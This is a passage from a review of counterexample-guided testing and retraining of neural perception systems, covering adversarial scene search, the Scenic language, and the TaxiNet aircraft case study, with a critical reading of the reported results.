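With k = 0, the network incurs a penalty whenever its confidence in a wrong answer exceeds its confidence in the right one. With k = −0.1, it incurs a penalty only if the difference is more than 0.1. Dreossi and colleagues trained the network with five values of k and tested it on the original test set and on the images that the cross-entropy network had misclassified.

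| k | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, counterexamples | Log-loss, original test set | Log-loss, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

They concluded that a negative k improves accuracy on counterexamples but lowers it on the original test set. They called the result "very preliminary" and asked for more experiments. The row for k = −0.01 contradicts this conclusion, with the best accuracy on the original test set and the worst on the counterexamples.

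There is a simpler explanation for the table, which is that these networks had learned very little. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that answers "50 per cent cow, 50 per cent not cow" for every image has a log-loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. All ten log-losses in the table are between 0.68 and 0.70. For the three most negative values of k, accuracy on the original test set is also about 50 per cent, as one would expect from guessing if about half the images contain cows. (The paper does not give the proportion.)

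The formula shows how this could happen. With two classes, the loss is max(0, k + 1 − 2p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If k is zero or negative, a network that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has zero loss, so training has nothing left to improve. A positive k would prevent this. With k = 0.5, for instance, the loss reaches zero only when p is at least 0.75.

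The high accuracy on counterexamples doesn't require any learning either. If eight of the nine images showed cows, a network that slightly favoured "cow" for every picture would score 0.89. With so few images, a single changed answer moves the score by 11 percentage points. This explanation is inferred from the published figures, but it fits them better than a real trade-off between ordinary and difficult images does. Hinge loss may not be the cause, since the retrained network that used it reached about 92 per cent. The paper does not give the value of k for that run.

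### Changing the controller or the training goal

The Berkeley group later tried changing how the car uses the network's output without changing the network. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching traffic cones with another car behind it. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones. The controller slowed the car to a moderate speed when the network detected cones, and braked only once the estimated distance fell below a threshold.

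With a threshold of 25 metres, the network sometimes estimated that distant cones were closer than that, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. Ghosh and colleagues used these failures to build a simple model of the network's errors, then chose new controller settings that would be safe under that model. The next search found only a few failures, all involving a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. After another update, the threshold was 16.5 metres and the falsifier found no more failures.

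The final error model used just 40 counterexamples. Ghosh and colleagues say that, in their experience, improving the controller makes the system safer with far less data than improving the network, but their two case studies don't compare the approaches directly.

Other researchers have put the system's requirements into the network's training. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, turned ranked safety rules into a score and used it as a reward when fine-tuning perception models. In simulation, systems with these models were safer than those with ordinary ones. The reward addresses a weakness of both losses in the cow experiment, which penalise a missed cow equally whether it is far away or directly in front of the car.

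A third option is to correct the network's output before the controller receives it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that would be safe with perfect perception and looks for corrections that keep it safe with a real network. The method needs bounds on how large perception errors can be before the system becomes unsafe. These bounds are difficult to calculate directly, so it uses another neural network to estimate them from data.

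## Searching scenes with gradients and scene-description programs

The samplers in the 2018 experiments used at most a detector's outputs, whereas pixel-level attacks such as the fast gradient sign method also use the network's gradient. Jain and colleagues extended that gradient from the image's pixels to the scene's parameters, so that it gives the direction in which to turn a car or move the camera. Around the same time, members of the Berkeley group developed the scene-description language Scenic. They then used search and retraining on an experimental aircraft system from Boeing.

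### Following the gradient back to the scene

An ordinary renderer turns scene settings into a picture, but gives no derivatives. A differentiable renderer also calculates how much each pixel would change if a setting changed slightly. With one of these, Jain and colleagues could convert existing pixel-level attacks by a simple substitution. Wherever the attack has x + δ, a picture plus a pixel change, they write θ + π, a scene plus a scene change, and render the result. (Their θ is the point m used above.) The fast gradient sign method then becomes

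π = α · sign(Jᵀ ∇ₓL)

Here α is the step size and J is a table of the renderer's derivatives, with one row per pixel value and one column per scene setting. Multiplying Jᵀ by the pixel gradient ∇ₓL applies the chain rule.

In an invented picture with two pixels, turning the car by one degree brightens the first pixel by 3 levels and darkens the second by 1. The loss rises by 0.2 for each level added to the first pixel and by 0.1 for each level added to the second. Turning the car by one degree therefore raises the loss by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the attack turns the car further in that direction.

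Jain and colleagues tested the image classifier VGG-16 on rendered objects from 12 classes, including aeroplanes, cars and benches. They compared three gradient attacks, which changed the camera angle and slightly deformed the objects, with sampling that changed only the camera angle. They sampled angles from a wide range of 0.75 radians (43 degrees) either way and a narrow range of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) either way.

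| Search method | Accuracy of VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 98.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 48.5 |
| Repeated fast gradient sign attack | 52.9 |
| Gradient descent attack | 65.7 |
| Halton sampling, wide range | 27.4 |
| Random sampling, wide range | 58.2 |
| Halton sampling, narrow range | 75.7 |
| Random sampling, narrow range | 83.0 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against the network's preference for the right answer, was the strongest of the three, but Halton sampling over the wide range did more damage. Jain and colleagues object that the sampling is inefficient, because they had to try five camera angles per object to get one useful picture. But their gradient attacks also took five steps per object, and each step needs a new rendering and a gradient calculation, so the attacks seem to have saved few or no renderings here. They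 should have a bigger advantage when many settings change at once, since five samples can cover a few camera angles far better than hundreds of settings.

A search that can change an object's shape might produce something people can't recognise either. To check this, Jain and colleagues showed 30 people 15 counterexamples each. The participants named the object correctly 98 per cent of the time, so the labels seem sound. They rated the realism of the changes at 6.35 out of 10 on average.

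### Attacking the retrained network again

Jain and colleagues then replaced half of the training pictures with counterexamples and retrained VGG-16. With counterexamples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy on the old counterexamples rose from 48.5 to 95.0 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 98.0. The retrained network's accuracy was 87.9 per cent when they ran the attack on it again.

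The second test is stricter because the attack follows the retrained network's gradient, so it can find weaknesses that survived retraining or that retraining created. The old counterexamples only show whether the network still makes the mistakes it made before retraining. The second test used 232 pictures, so the 87.9 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points.

The difference between the tests was far larger for ResNet-50, a second classifier. After retraining on fast gradient sign counterexamples, it classified 93.8 per cent of the old gradient descent counterexamples correctly, but its accuracy under a new gradient descent attack was 33.1 per cent. The original ResNet-50 had scored 61.2 per cent under that attack, although on a larger set of pictures. Retraining may therefore have made this network easier to attack, which the first test alone would not have shown.

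These results are for classification, where the network only has to name one object. There is less evidence for object detection, and it is less encouraging. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues attacked SqueezeDet, the car detector from the 2018 work, on synthetic street scenes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall into one score per object class and averages over the classes. The attack lowered mAP from 99.4 to 65.9 per cent. Retraining raised it by only about 7 points on counterexamples, to 72.8 per cent, and lowered it by about 15 points on ordinary scenes, to 84.7 per cent.

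### Describing likely scenes in Scenic

Gradients help find scenes that cause failures but, like a plain modification space, do not show how common those scenes are on a road. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of placing 12 cars uniformly at random. Many would face sideways or backwards, and some would overlap.

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The shortest useful one for driving has two lines, "ego = Car" and "Car", which create the car carrying the camera and a second car. A library supplies the defaults, so each car appears at a random point on a road and faces the direction of traffic. The user can override these defaults, for example by placing the second car 20 to 40 metres ahead and letting it deviate from the road's direction by up to 5 degrees. The user can also require that the second car be visible, for example, and Scenic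 discards scenes that break such requirements.

This only partly answers the objection about likelihood, because someone still has to find out how common each setting is. In the main case study, car colours followed real statistics, but the 13 car models were all equally likely. A failure rate measured with that program would be an estimate for a world with those proportions of colours and models.

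### Retraining on a kind of scene

Scenic also lets a researcher choose training pictures by type, without first collecting a detector's failures. In the journal version of *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this for scenes in which one car partly hides another. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 pictures that other researchers had captured while a car drove automatically in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They then replaced 250 of these (5 per cent) with pictures of overlapping cars, generated in the same game by a short Scenic program. Each test set had 200 pictures, and the scores are averages over eight training runs with different random selections.

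| Training pictures | Precision, overlapping cars (%) | Recall, overlapping cars (%) | Precision, original type (%) | Recall, original type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 original | 62.8 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 37.1 |
| 4,750 original, 250 overlapping | 68.9 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 37.0 |

This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2018 experiment. The training set stayed the same size, so the gain did not come from having more pictures, and the test pictures were chosen without regard to whether a detector had failed on them. The six-point gain in precision is probably real, because it is about 2.5 times its standard error if the spreads reported for the eight runs are standard deviations. The gain in recall could easily be noise.

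In another experiment, the researchers started from one failure, a picture of a single car that SqueezeDet had detected as three. They varied one or two features at a time, generating 150 pictures for each variation, and concluded that the car's closeness to the camera, its viewing angle and its model all contributed to the failure. They then replaced 400 of 4,000 training pictures with new scenes of close cars. Precision on an ordinary test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. Replacing the same number with cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed picture lowered precision to 78.7 per cent, presumably because the detector overfitted to one scene.

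All these test pictures came from the game. Earlier researchers had found that detectors trained on the automatically captured pictures worked well on real photographs, but this does not show that adding overlapping cars would also improve detection in real photographs.

### Turning failures into rules

The 2018 conclusion about white cars on forest roads was based only on failures, but Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) also used successes in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*. They generated 950 scenes from a Scenic program, marked each as correct or incorrect, and used standard algorithms to search for simple rules separating the two groups. They then added the resulting rule to the program, generated 500 new scenes and measured the failure rate again.

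In one scenario, a car cuts across a striped traffic island. SqueezeDet failed on 34.7 per cent of these scenes. The failure rate rose to 87.2 per cent under the best rule, which restricted the scenes to one car model within 8.84 metres of the camera, in part of the area. Rules from the other three versions of the method raised it to between 67 and 73 per cent. In another scenario, the best rule raised the rate only from 27.7 to 44.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest using these rules for retraining but did not test this.

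### The taxiing aircraft

*VERIFAI* describes the group's toolkit, VerifAI, which combines scene search, error tables and retraining. A user can define the modification space with a Scenic program, choose a sampler and state a requirement for the whole system. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the toolkit on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system. This test was more demanding than the cow experiment because the researchers measured how often the complete system failed before and after retraining.

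TaxiNet has a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the researchers also wanted to start it up to 8 metres away, they used a version that allows time to recover:

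F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ends at 30 seconds. The search used the flight simulator X-Plane and varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not guess the gaps in advance.

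In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. It consistently performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings.

A third failure, harder to explain, was that TaxiNet did poorly on clear afternoons, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also replayed the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault was in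 the network and not the controller.

They retrained the network in three ways, always with a completely new training set of the original size.

| Training set | Runs meeting the requirement (%) | Runs leaving the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55 | 9.1 |
| Random scenes from the general Scenic program | 82 | 3.9 |
| Halton-sampled scenes | 83 | 0.6 |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86 | 0.5 |

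Most of the improvement came from the images in the second row, which covered a wide range of conditions but were not chosen based on where TaxiNet failed. Concentrating on the difficult parts of the runway added a few more points. This helped at the crossing, though the aircraft still usually strayed by several metres there, and made performance worse elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but add that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

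The appendix to the full version, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), also reports the comparison missing from the 2018 detector experiment, between adding failure images and adding the same number of general ones. The experiment started from the network that met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs and added 20 per cent more images. Adding general images raised the rate to 85 per cent. Adding images from conditions where the search had found many failures left it at 82 per cent, and adding images of the runway crossing lowered it to 73 per cent.

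This is the strongest evidence in the group's work against assuming that failures make the best training data. It covers one small network and apparently one training run per method, so it doesn't show that the approach fails in general. The later taxiing study described above showed a clear improvement.

### Retraining tested on real images

By 2026, researchers could replace hand-built road scenes with learned models that generate driving video. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* guides its search with gradients, as Jain and colleagues did. Other researchers have retrained models on generated scenes and measured the results on real camera images, which the 2018 experiments left to future work.

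Unequal training time can distort such comparisons. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that many earlier studies trained a network first on synthetic images and then on real ones, for twice as many epochs in total as the network trained only on real images. When both networks trained for the same number of epochs, the advantage of synthetic data became negligible. The same study did find consistent gains from a new method that inserts objects into driving videos, using synthetic samples equal to less than 2 per cent of the data.

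Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, built a modern version of the 2018 loop. They worked with nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes, and a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras. In each round:

1. They test the detector on real validation scenes and pick the 75 with the lowest scores.
2. They find training scenes with a similar layout and similar movement of the car.
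3. A GPT-6 model edits these scenes, inserting the kinds of object that the detector had missed or changing the weather.
4. A video generator turns each edited image into a labelled video.
5. They retrain the detector on the real images and all the synthetic ones made so far.

They compared this with regenerating the whole training set without choosing any targets.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP on real images (%) |
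|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Real images and regenerated training set | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Real images and one round of targeted scenes | 0.17 | 44.2 |
| Real images and three rounds of targeted scenes | 0.48 | 46.0 |

The targeted scenes gave about three times the gain with half as many synthetic frames. Extra training cannot explain the difference, because all the detectors made 24 passes through their data and the regenerated set was larger. The result is good evidence that synthetic scenes can improve detection on real images, at least when the real images come from the same collection as the training data.

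This result is weaker evidence that the gain comes from targeting the detector's failures. The regenerated videos repeat existing scenes, while the targeted ones contain new objects, so adding new objects anywhere might have helped too. Yao and colleagues did try choosing scenes at random, but they report only how this changed the editing, not how well a detector trained on the results performed. They also chose the targets from the same 150 validation scenes they used for the final scores. They never edited or trained on those scenes, but they still designed the synthetic data around the detector's mistakes on them. A separate set of real scenes would give a fairer score.

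Labels from learned generators are also less reliable than those from the 2018 program. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-6 plan all its edits at once, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions left the target area unchanged, but the system accepted them anyway. Training on those images would teach the detector to report objects that aren't there. Their full method checks each edit and lets the model try again.

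An inserted object can also cause a failure by looking artificial. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) faced this problem because it added hazards to real camera images to test whether driving models would react. A separate object detector found 99.3 per cent of the inserted objects visible to the front camera, so the objects were at least recognisable. The driving models that use a single image also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles, which is stronger evidence that their failures were not due to the objects looking artificial.
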